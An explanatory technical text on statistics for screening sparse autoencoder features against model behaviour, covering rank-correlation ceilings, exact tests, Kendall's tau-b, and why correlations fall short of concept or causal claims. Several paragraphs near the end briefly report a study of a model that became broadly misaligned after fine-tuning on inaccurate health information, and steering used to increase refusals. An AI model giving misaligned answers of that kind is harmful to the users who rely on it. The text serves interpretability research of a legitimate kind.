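Tied values each get the average of the ranks they would have occupied, called a midrank. If a feature fires on five of 500 prompts, the 495 silent prompts all get rank 248, and the other five get ranks 496 to 500. Spearman's rho is then Pearson's correlation between midranks. The shortcut formula with $d_i^2$ no longer applies, and would give a feature this sparse a correlation of about 0.49 even if it were unrelated to the behaviour.

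The ties limit how high rho can go. Suppose a feature fires on a fraction $f$ of prompts, with no ties among its positive activations or among the outcomes. Rescale the ranks to run from 0 to 1, so that the outcome's ranks $U$ have variance 1/12. Without ties, the silent prompts would occupy the interval from 0 to $1-f$, with a variance of $(1-f)^2/12$ around their own average. Giving them all the same midrank removes this variance from a share $1-f$ of the prompts. The feature's midranks $G$ therefore have variance

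$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = \frac{1}{12} - (1-f)\,\frac{(1-f)^2}{12} = \frac{1-(1-f)^3}{12}.$$

The correlation is highest when the feature fires on the prompts with the highest outcomes, in the same order. $U$ then equals $G$ on those prompts, and on the silent ones it varies around $G$ with an average difference of zero. The covariance of $G$ and $U$ is therefore equal to the variance of $G$, and

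$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(G)\operatorname{Var}(U)}} = \sqrt{1-(1-f)^3}.$$

Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data*, prove a more general result for two variables that may both have many zeros. Their version of rho does not adjust for the smaller spread of midranks, so its maximum here is $1-(1-f)^3$, without the square root. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) derives limits for counts, which would apply to a feature pooled by counting the tokens on which it fires.

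The expression under the root equals $3f(1-f) + f^3$. The first term is the contribution of whether the feature fires, and the second is the contribution of how strongly it fires. For a rare feature the second term is negligible:

| Share of prompts on which the feature fires | Highest possible rho | Highest possible rho if all activations are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
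| 10% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.87 |

If a feature fires on 1% of prompts, its highest possible rank correlation is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.207. With 500 prompts, a feature must fire on at least eight to be able to pass.

A feature that fires on exactly the five highest-scoring of 500 prompts has a rho of 0.17. The usual approximation gives a p-value of about 0.0001, so the feature fails. But there are about 255 billion ways to choose five prompts from 500, and only one gives the top five. If the bottom five counts as equally extreme, the exact p-value is about $8 \times 10^{-12}$. The approximation treats the sum of five random ranks as normally distributed, which here overstates the p-value by a factor of more than ten million.

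### Exact rank tests

The simplest remedy is to keep the rank statistic and replace the approximate p-value with an exact one or one from a permutation test. If a researcher records only whether each feature fires, the null distribution of the rank sum depends only on the outcomes and the number of prompts on which the feature fires. Features that fire on the same number of prompts can therefore share one table, which reduces the computing needed. With exact p-values, a feature that fires on the three highest-scoring prompts can pass the Bonferroni threshold.

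Shuffling the outcomes many times and recording the largest rho in the whole screen each time would give a threshold close to 0.2 in a typical screen, which is too high for rare features to reach. Westfall and Young's version avoids this by recording the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead.

The test on rank sums is the rank-sum test, also known as the Mann–Whitney test. It compares two groups by checking, for every pair with one member from each group, which member has the higher value. The share of pairs won by the first group is the AUC, which the rank-biserial correlation rescales to run from −1 to 1:

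$$r_{rb} = 2\,\text{AUC} - 1 .$$

*Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness* (2026) used this combination to compare a Llama model's behaviour in emotional and neutral trials. Four measures of behaviour, none of them SAE features, all differed significantly after Bonferroni correction, with small to medium rank-biserial correlations. The paper wrongly states that Bonferroni correction assumes independent tests.

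The groups can be the prompts where a feature fires and those where it is silent. The rank-biserial correlation then has no ceiling below 1, and the feature that fires on the five highest-scoring prompts reaches 1. Spearman's rho for such a yes/no feature is approximately

$$\rho \approx r_{rb}\sqrt{3f(1-f)},$$

so rho combines how well the feature separates the outcomes with how often it fires.

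The choice of groups affects the effect size but not the test. For the earlier feature, which fires on 10 of 100 failures and none of 400 successes, the rank-biserial correlation is 0.10 if the groups are failures and successes. This is the difference in how often the feature fires. If the groups are firing and silent prompts, the correlation is 0.82, which is the difference in how often the model fails. A researcher looking for warning signs will usually want the second figure, along with the number of prompts on which the feature fired.

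### Kendall's tau-b

The version of Kendall's tau that most software uses for tied data is tau-b. If $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs,

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{N_x\,N_y}},$$

where $N_x$ is the number of pairs with different activations and $N_y$ the number with different outcomes. This reduces the effect of ties without removing it. By the same reasoning as for rho, the ceiling is $\sqrt{1-(1-f)^2}$, which is only 0.14 for a feature that fires on 1% of prompts.

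Tau-b has the same problem with approximate p-values. For a rare null feature, its variance is about 1.5 times that of tau without ties, according to a formula by Pohle and colleagues. With the correct variance, the feature that fires on the top five prompts has a $z$ of 3.9, the same as with Spearman's rho. A program that uses the variance for untied data would give p-values that are too small.

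Pohle and colleagues prefer Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which divides $C - D$ by $C + D$ and so ignores tied pairs. Gamma can always reach 1, but a feature that fires only on the highest-scoring prompt also gets a gamma of 1. For a null feature that fires on five of 500 prompts, gamma has a standard deviation of 0.26. Gamma is therefore a reasonable effect size but a poor way to rank features.

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used tau-b to compare whole SAEs instead of screening features for a behaviour. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how well a language model could predict from a feature's description when the feature would fire. They scored steering by how well adding a feature's direction to the activations pushed the steered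 model's answers towards a concept.

Over the 4,005 pairs of SAEs, tau-b between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a permutation p-value of 0.0002 and a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are few ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. Tau-b suits this comparison because the two scores have unrelated scales, and only the order of the SAEs matters to someone choosing between them.

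Wang and colleagues then recomputed the steering scores using only features that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. Tau-b fell to 0.082, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. They conclude that the association vanishes and can even turn negative. The data support a weaker claim, since the interval includes modest positive values and none of the negative subgroup results was significant. The subgroup results also need correcting for multiple tests. Before this selection, six of the 14 subgroups had p-values below 0.05, but only two pass a Bonferroni threshold of $0.05/14$.

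### Whether a feature fires and how strongly

A single correlation combines two questions that a researcher may want to keep apart. Arends and colleagues split rank association into a part that involves the zeros and a part among the positive values. A screen can do something similar with two tests per feature:

1. Compare the outcomes of firing and silent prompts with an exact rank-sum test.
2. Among the firing prompts only, compute Spearman's rho between activation and outcome.

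Suppose a feature for arithmetic fires weakly on word problems, which the model often gets wrong, and strongly on plain sums, which it gets right. The feature is silent on other prompts, where failures are rare. Failures are then most common at intermediate activations, so the overall rho could be close to zero. The first test would show that failures are more common when the feature fires, and the second would show that they become rarer as it fires more strongly.

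The two results are independent for a null feature, because which outcomes fall on the firing prompts does not affect their order there. Running both tests doubles the total to 32,768, which raises the Bonferroni threshold for a correlation only from 0.207 to 0.213. However, even a perfect ordering needs at least ten firing prompts for the second test to pass Bonferroni correction. Five prompts have only 120 possible orders, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.017. For most rare features, a screen of 500 prompts can therefore test only whether firing matters.

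### When Pearson and Spearman disagree

Computing both correlations for a hit helps to show what kind of association it is. They can differ for several reasons:

| Situation | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| The feature fires on one prompt of 500, which has by far the longest answer | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| One extreme activation hides a trend (the six prompts above) | −0.11 | 0.66 |
| The outcome rises steeply with a normally distributed activation $x$, as $e^{2x}$ | 0.27 | 1.00 |
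| The feature fires with equal strength on the top 1% of a normally distributed outcome | 0.27 | 0.17 |

An outlier can make Pearson's correlation too high or too low. Removing the most extreme prompt and recomputing both correlations will usually reveal the problem. Curvature tends to make Spearman's rho larger than Pearson's correlation, and taking logarithms of the outcome or the activation should shrink the gap. Even if the two correlations agree, the association may be an artefact, since a group of near-identical prompts can raise both.

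Sparsity often makes Spearman's rho smaller than Pearson's correlation, even when nothing is wrong with the feature. In the last row of the table, only Pearson's correlation passes the Bonferroni threshold. Ranks discard how far the top outcomes are from the rest, and here that distance is part of the evidence. A low rho alone is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a rare feature, and the first thing to check should be the number of prompts on which it fires.

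Accepting a feature if either correlation passes doubles the number of tests that the correction has to count.

### Feature screens that used ranks

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, looked for features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source and recorded each feature's maximum activation in each text. They ranked features mainly by Cohen's $d$. To check whether the choice of measure mattered, they also ranked the 16,384 features of one SAE by AUC and by how much more often each feature fired on reasoning than on web text. To be selected, a feature needed an AUC of at least 0.6, a $d$ of at least 0.3 and a Bonferroni-corrected rank-sum p-value of at most 0.01.

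The top 100 features by each measure overlapped substantially. Under both alternative rankings, the selected features had an average $d$ of 0.83 and an average AUC of 0.667. Normally distributed data with that $d$ would have an AUC of 0.72.

With 1,000 texts in each group, an AUC of 0.6 is more than seven standard deviations from 0.5, so the significance requirement excluded no feature that had passed the AUC cut-off. The AUC cut-off excluded every feature that fired on fewer than 20% of the reasoning texts, because a feature that fires on a share $f$ of them has an AUC of at most $0.5 + f/2$, which it reaches only if it never fires on web text. A feature that fired on 10% of the reasoning texts and on no web text would have an AUC of 0.55 and could not have qualified. The formula printed in the paper would be stricter still, because it gives ties no credit and would assign the same feature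 an AUC of 0.10.

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, computed Pearson and Spearman correlations between SAE features and several measures of error on multiple-choice questions. One measure was the margin by which a Gemma 3 model preferred the correct answer to the strongest wrong one. They used eight datasets and almost 1.5 million prompts, with each question in several formats and answer orders. For this analysis, they used at most 1,000 features in each setting, prioritising those active on the most prompts. Among other conditions, a feature had to be active on at least 100 prompts in at least one setting to be shortlisted for later experiments.

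Requiring a feature to be active on a minimum number of prompts is sensible, but it does not remove the ceiling on rho. A dataset of 4,000 questions, each asked in three formats and four answer orders, has up to 48,000 prompts. A feature active on 100 of them is active on only 0.2%, so its Spearman correlation with the margin cannot exceed 0.08. Ranking features by rho would put it below common features with much weaker associations. The 12 versions of each question also form a cluster, so a p-value that treated them as independent would be too small.

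Guo and colleagues compared ways to choose features for ablation, including rank tests. Ablation removes a feature's contribution from the activations. For each task, they used each method to select up to ten features, then ablated them while the model answered new prompts. In every combination of model and task, features chosen by rank tests or by correlation changed the answers less, on average, than features chosen from the model's gradients, which directly estimate the effect of removing a feature. A rank test is less sensitive to extreme values than Pearson's correlation, but both measure association, and a strongly associated feature may have little effect on the output.

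## What a surviving correlation does not show

A feature that passes a sound correction is probably associated with the outcome in the population the prompts came from. Researchers usually want to claim more, for example that the feature represents a particular concept or helps cause the behaviour. The GPT-2 screen by Moghadasi and Ghaderi is a good first example because they published the checks that overturned their initial interpretation.

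### The word "keys"

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested 24,576 features on 300 sentences. Of these features, 146 passed Holm's correction and 105 had a Cohen's $d$ beyond 0.8 in either direction. The top feature, number 17,491, had a $d$ of 2.93. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written descriptions of SAE features, describes it as a feature for cryptographic keys. Moghadasi and Ghaderi at first inferred from this that the words "the keys" activated the model's direction for cryptographic keys, which then disrupted its choice of the right name.

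The feature fired on 42 failures and 3 successes, and the 45 sentences containing "the keys" had the same split. Checking each sentence for that phrase would predict failure with an AUC of 0.838, compared with 0.839 for the feature.

Many of the other hits seem to reflect the same fact. The ten top-ranked features all had a $d$ between 2.66 and 2.93, and a classifier did no better with all ten (0.837) than with the first alone. The pooling rule favoured features that respond to the object, because it averaged over the last three tokens. In a sentence that ends "John gave the keys to", those tokens are "the", "keys" and "to".

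The presence of "the keys" correlates with failure at 0.76. If a feature correlates with the phrase at 0.35 and has no other connection to failure, its expected correlation with failure is 0.27. For 300 prompts and 24,576 features, 0.27 is about the Bonferroni threshold for the textbook test. The threshold for Welch's test would be somewhat higher, but an SAE can easily contain dozens of features that overlap this much with one common phrase.

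After Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the "keys" sentences, only 5 hits remained and the largest $d$ fell to 1.40. But a classifier on the model's raw activations reached an AUC of 0.929, so the activations contain some information about failure beyond "the keys". Holm's correction worked as intended, and most of the associations are presumably real, but a reader who counted the 146 hits as 146 separate findings would be badly misled.

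A researcher can check for this without running the model again by shuffling the outcomes only among sentences with the same object. Feature 17,491 could not have passed this test. It varies only within the 45 "keys" sentences, and three successes can fall among 45 sentences in 14,190 ways. Its exact p-value therefore cannot be lower than 0.00007, which is above the threshold of about 0.000002.

To test whether the feature caused the model's failures on the "keys" sentences, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated it by subtracting its activation times its decoder direction at every token. If the feature were the cause, accuracy should have risen towards the 93% the model achieved on other sentences. Instead it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two.

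Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that the feature is not a sufficient cause of failure, but ablation tests whether a feature is necessary. Testing sufficiency would mean adding the feature to sentences about a drink or a book and checking whether the model began to fail. The result also doesn't prove that the feature plays no part. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two components, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1. Removing just one of them doesn't change the output, but removing both does. Nine other features in the GPT-2 screen had nearly the same association with failure, so ablating all ten together would be more informative. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also point out that the damage may occur before layer 8, where they intervened.

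They also ran the screen on all five randomly generated sets of sentences. The model failed on most "keys" sentences in each set, but feature 17,491 came first in only one. Three other features came first in the remaining four sets, one of them twice. They had ranked second, third and fifth in the original screen. Near-ties are enough to explain this, because the standard error of a $d$ this large is roughly 0.2 with these sample sizes, and the gap between first and tenth place was only 0.27.

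### From correlation to concept

A feature's description usually comes from a language model that has read the texts on which the feature fires most strongly. The description may be accurate for those texts but wrong for the prompts in a screen. Reading the prompts on which a hit fires takes a few minutes and would expose a confusion like the one over "keys". Reading them helps less when a concept nearly always occurs with particular wording, as step-by-step reasoning does with phrases such as "let us".

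In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) edited text to test whether features detect reasoning or only words that are common in it. In each of 22 configurations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary web text. For each feature, they inserted a few of the tokens that activated it most strongly into the web text. A feature that detects reasoning should respond only weakly to an isolated word such as "therefore".

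Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 90% of the features responded with a $d$ of at least 0.2. This count is generous because it includes small effects and takes the strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens. In the 14 configurations that used the three main models, between 23% and 66% of the features responded with a $d$ of at least 0.8.

Ma and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, 248 of the features that had not responded. For each feature, Gemini proposed what it detects, wrote text that fitted the proposal but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning text that had activated the feature. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the earlier maximum activation, and a paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than a twentieth. One text that activated a feature was a complaint, beginning with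 "Okay", about a noisy coffee machine. None of the 248 features met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

None of the 248 features passed, but the test may have been too strict for any feature to pass, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. Running the procedure on features known to track a concept through paraphrases would help to show whether it was too strict. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features and accept that a model may spread reasoning over many.

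They also explain why an SAE might favour surface cues. Suppose reasoning text always adds a cue of strength 1 in one direction, and a component of total size 1 that varies from text to text and is spread over 400 other directions. If the SAE penalises the sum of its activations at a rate of 0.2, the best code shrinks each entry by 0.1 and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps 0.9 of its strength. The other component has a typical size of only 0.05 in each direction, and by their theorem at most 5.4% of its squared size survives on average. The calculation assumes that the SAE already contains all these directions and ignores how it was trained, so it only illustrates how an SAE could favour a cue.

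The insertion test, including the search for candidate features, took about an hour per configuration on one A100 GPU. The search for counterexamples took about two hours more.

### From correlation to cause

Suppose two features, A and B, have equal activations on every prompt, and the output equals their common value. The model might compute the output from A alone, from B alone, or as 3A − 2B. All three rules give the same output on every prompt, so no correlation, rank test or regression can distinguish them. But increasing A alone by 1 would raise the output by 1 under the first rule, by 0 under the second and by 3 under the third.

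Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $V$ be the set of directions in which the activations vary across prompts. Adding a linear term that is constant along $V$ to the model's response leaves the output on every prompt unchanged, but it can change the response to an intervention that moves the activations in other directions. Unless something else restricts the response, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign for that intervention. At a given token position, the activations from 500 prompts can vary in at most 499 dimensions, while the activations of many current models have thousands.

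A researcher with access to the model does not have to rely on such data, because the response is something the model can compute. Guo and colleagues define the attribution of an intervention as

$$\alpha = E\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big],$$

where $H$ is the activations, $\Delta$ the change that the intervention makes to them and $\nabla F$ the gradient of the output. For an ablation, $\Delta$ is minus the feature's activation times its direction. The attribution is the effect that the intervention would have if the output responded in a straight line.

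They compare $\alpha$ with $\rho$, the change predicted by a regression of the output on the feature. The gap splits exactly into three terms:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e .$$

The term $s$ reflects curvature, which makes the slope across prompts differ from the model's sensitivity at each prompt. The term $c$ arises because other activations vary with the feature across prompts, but the intervention does not edit them. It also covers edits at token positions that the regression leaves out. The term $e$ appears when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together, as they can in an ablation.

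The gap was large in all four pairs of model and SAE that Guo and colleagues studied. When they steered along the selected features, the median attribution was between 2.8% and 4.6% of the regression coefficient. They also ablated features one at a time and, wherever this had any effect, checked whether each method had predicted its direction:

| Model | Gradient correct | Regression correct |
|---|---|---|
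| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The regression did worse than a coin toss, but this does not mean that correlations usually point the wrong way. Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as an error, and their regression used only the last token, so it predicted no change for any feature that fires only on earlier tokens. Averaging activations over positions removed most of this problem, but the regressions still overstated the effects overall.

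One backward pass per prompt gives the attribution of every feature, so 500 passes would cover the whole running example. Ablating each of the 16,384 features would take 8.2 million forward passes, although ablating only 20 hits would take 10,000. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, chose attribution to avoid so many passes, since they typically use an SAE with 2 million features. They studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They selected 100 features by the difference in attribution between misaligned and aligned answers, and another 100 by the difference in activation between the misaligned model and an aligned one. The attribution group contained more features that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the activation group did.

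Gradient-based attribution predicts the effects of small changes best. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's maximum activation, the prediction was off by more than half the predicted size for most features. It therefore makes sense to choose candidates by attribution and then intervene on them at the intended strength. Khera's ablation tests show how to control false discoveries at that stage.

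### Steering with correlated features

Correlation can still be a useful way to choose features for steering. In CorrSteer, the method that Cho and colleagues developed, the researcher correlates each feature's activation on the generated tokens with whether the answer was good. The method takes the most positively correlated feature in each layer and adds its direction to the activations while the model writes. The strength is the feature's average activation on good answers. On Gemma 2 2B, the results were as follows:

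| Test | No steering | Single best feature | One feature per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 52.2% | 53.0% | 55.5% |
| Refusing harmful requests (HarmBench) | 46.6% | 46.6% | 73.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 54.4% | 53.6% | 40.3% |

The gain on HarmBench is impressive, but the test had only 108 requests, and the steered score had a standard deviation of about 9 points across five random seeds. The model's score on a test that includes needless refusals stayed at about 87%, so it was not simply refusing everything. Control runs with shuffled labels and randomly chosen features indicated that the gains came from how the features were selected, not from steering itself. On mathematics, steering one feature per layer reduced performance on average, and the standard deviation across seeds was 24 points.

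CorrSteer treats a correlation only as a reason to try a feature. One version keeps a feature only if it improves performance on validation data. On Llama 3.1 8B, this version kept features in 27 of 31 layers for HarmBench but in only 5 of 31 for MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test. The share of correlated features that are useful can therefore vary widely between tasks, and the correlations alone don't show how large it is.

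This is compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding that features selected by gradient had larger average effects than those selected by correlation. A feature with a modest effect may be enough when CorrSteer adds one in every layer. CorrSteer also needs no backward passes, which makes it attractive when memory is limited. Validation takes the most compute, because the model has to generate answers again for each feature or combination tested.

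### Comparing a trained model with random ones

A real association can also have little to do with what the model learned in training. This may have been true of the random BERT model whose activations correlated with the sentiment of film reviews. SAEs trained on random networks can also produce features that look interpretable.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes using random networks as the null hypothesis. The researcher runs the same analysis on the trained model and on randomised copies, then counts how many copies do at least as well as the trained model. The p-value comes from the add-one formula used in permutation tests, so twenty copies are enough to reach 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained model.

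The paper tries this on probes, using 100 randomised copies. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, remained significant only in the middle layers. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160M. The random copies kept the trained word embeddings, which already explained about 45% of the variance in location. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The last layers of the trained model did significantly better, but they beat the random copies by only about 25 standard deviations, while the embeddings had beaten random guessing by about 100.

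The comparison measures what BERT's trained layers add, and much of the information about parts of speech is already available from the words themselves. The result therefore does not show that the early layers lack this information.

In a feature screen, the researcher would keep the trained model's outcomes, take the activations from the randomised copies, and record the largest correlation for each copy. The GPT-2 screen would probably do badly in this comparison, because a random network still gives the token "keys" its own vector, and a direction that singled it out would correlate with GPT-2's failures at about 0.76. The comparison would then not support a learned mechanism, though GPT-2 would still fail on "the keys".

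Running 500 prompts through 100 random copies of a small model takes little compute, but training a new SAE on each copy takes a lot. Alternatives that need less compute include applying a random rotation to the trained model's activations or resetting a single block of layers. A rotation before the SAE encoder tests a narrower question, whether the SAE's learned directions do better than arbitrary ones. The researcher should say which kind of randomisation the test used.

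### Features that pass null tests and fail ablation

Rejecting random alternatives does not establish what the accepted features do, as *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows with SAEs trained on four layers of two Pythia models. It assigned each feature a concept, the next token most over-represented where the feature fired. A feature passed if that token was more than four times as common there as in the text overall. Sixteen null candidates, including random directions and scrambled features, were all easily rejected, with no ratio above 1.2.

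The experiment then ablated the 150 most enriched features from each layer on separate text. A feature counted as supported if ablating it damaged predictions of its token significantly more than predictions elsewhere. Of the 405 features that could be assessed, 45% were supported, compared with 0.5% of control features that fired about as often and as strongly. The enrichment score was therefore informative, but more than half of the assessed high-scoring features failed the ablation test.

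Some failures may have been due to the test itself. The positive control was to ablate directions that gradients had identified as important for the same tokens. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions. In the larger model, ablating them often had the wrong relative effect, so the control could not validate the test. The detection rate for ordinary features may be lower than 90% even in the smaller model, because the control directions were chosen to have strong effects. A second intervention, which activated features where they were normally inactive, supported 65% of the features. At least one of the two interventions supported 70%.

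The same experiment contains a close parallel to "keys". It could not assess 191 features because their tokens were too rare in the test text. For 118 of these, the token was the "send" in "Townsend", and that token appeared in only one article in the text used for selection. Testing on different articles exposed the problem.

Checking hits this way requires fresh text and several ablations per feature, one for the feature and one for each matched control. Testing 20 hits with three controls each takes 80 ablations over the test prompts. Positive controls add to that total, but without them a negative result is hard to interpret.

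### From one SAE to the model

All these checks concern one SAE's features, and another SAE trained on the same model may have different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They matched features between two SAEs by similarity, once using the encoder and once using the decoder. A feature counted as shared if both methods gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared. For smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of features had no counterpart in any other SAE.

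These percentages depend on the design. Overlap was lower for SAEs with more features or more active features per token, and higher after longer training. An older design with a different sparsity penalty was more stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and found that a feature had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE. They compared only decoder directions, which is a less demanding test. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable with 64 active features per token, but almost none were stable with 256.

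A feature that does not reappear in a second SAE is not necessarily noise. Paulo and Belrose found that many unshared features had good descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features fired less often than stable ones, tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation, and had little effect on the model's predictions when removed. But as a group, the unstable features occupied much the same part of activation space in every SAE, which suggests that each SAE divided the same region differently. A hit among such features may reflect a real association that would appear under different features in a second SAE.

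Moghadasi and Ghaderi's five runs used new sentences but the same SAE, so they don't address this problem. The direct control is to train a second SAE with another seed, encode the same prompts, and look for a feature whose pooled activations closely follow those of the hit. This can take a lot of compute. Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on 8 billion tokens. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* offers a guide that needs less compute. Six statistics from a single SAE predicted which features were stable with an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone.

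A public SAE can also serve as the second SAE, but it may not be independent of the first. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so agreement between two of them could overstate how stable a feature is. For a concept as simple as "the keys", the researcher can avoid this problem by searching the prompts for the phrase and comparing failure rates with and without it.
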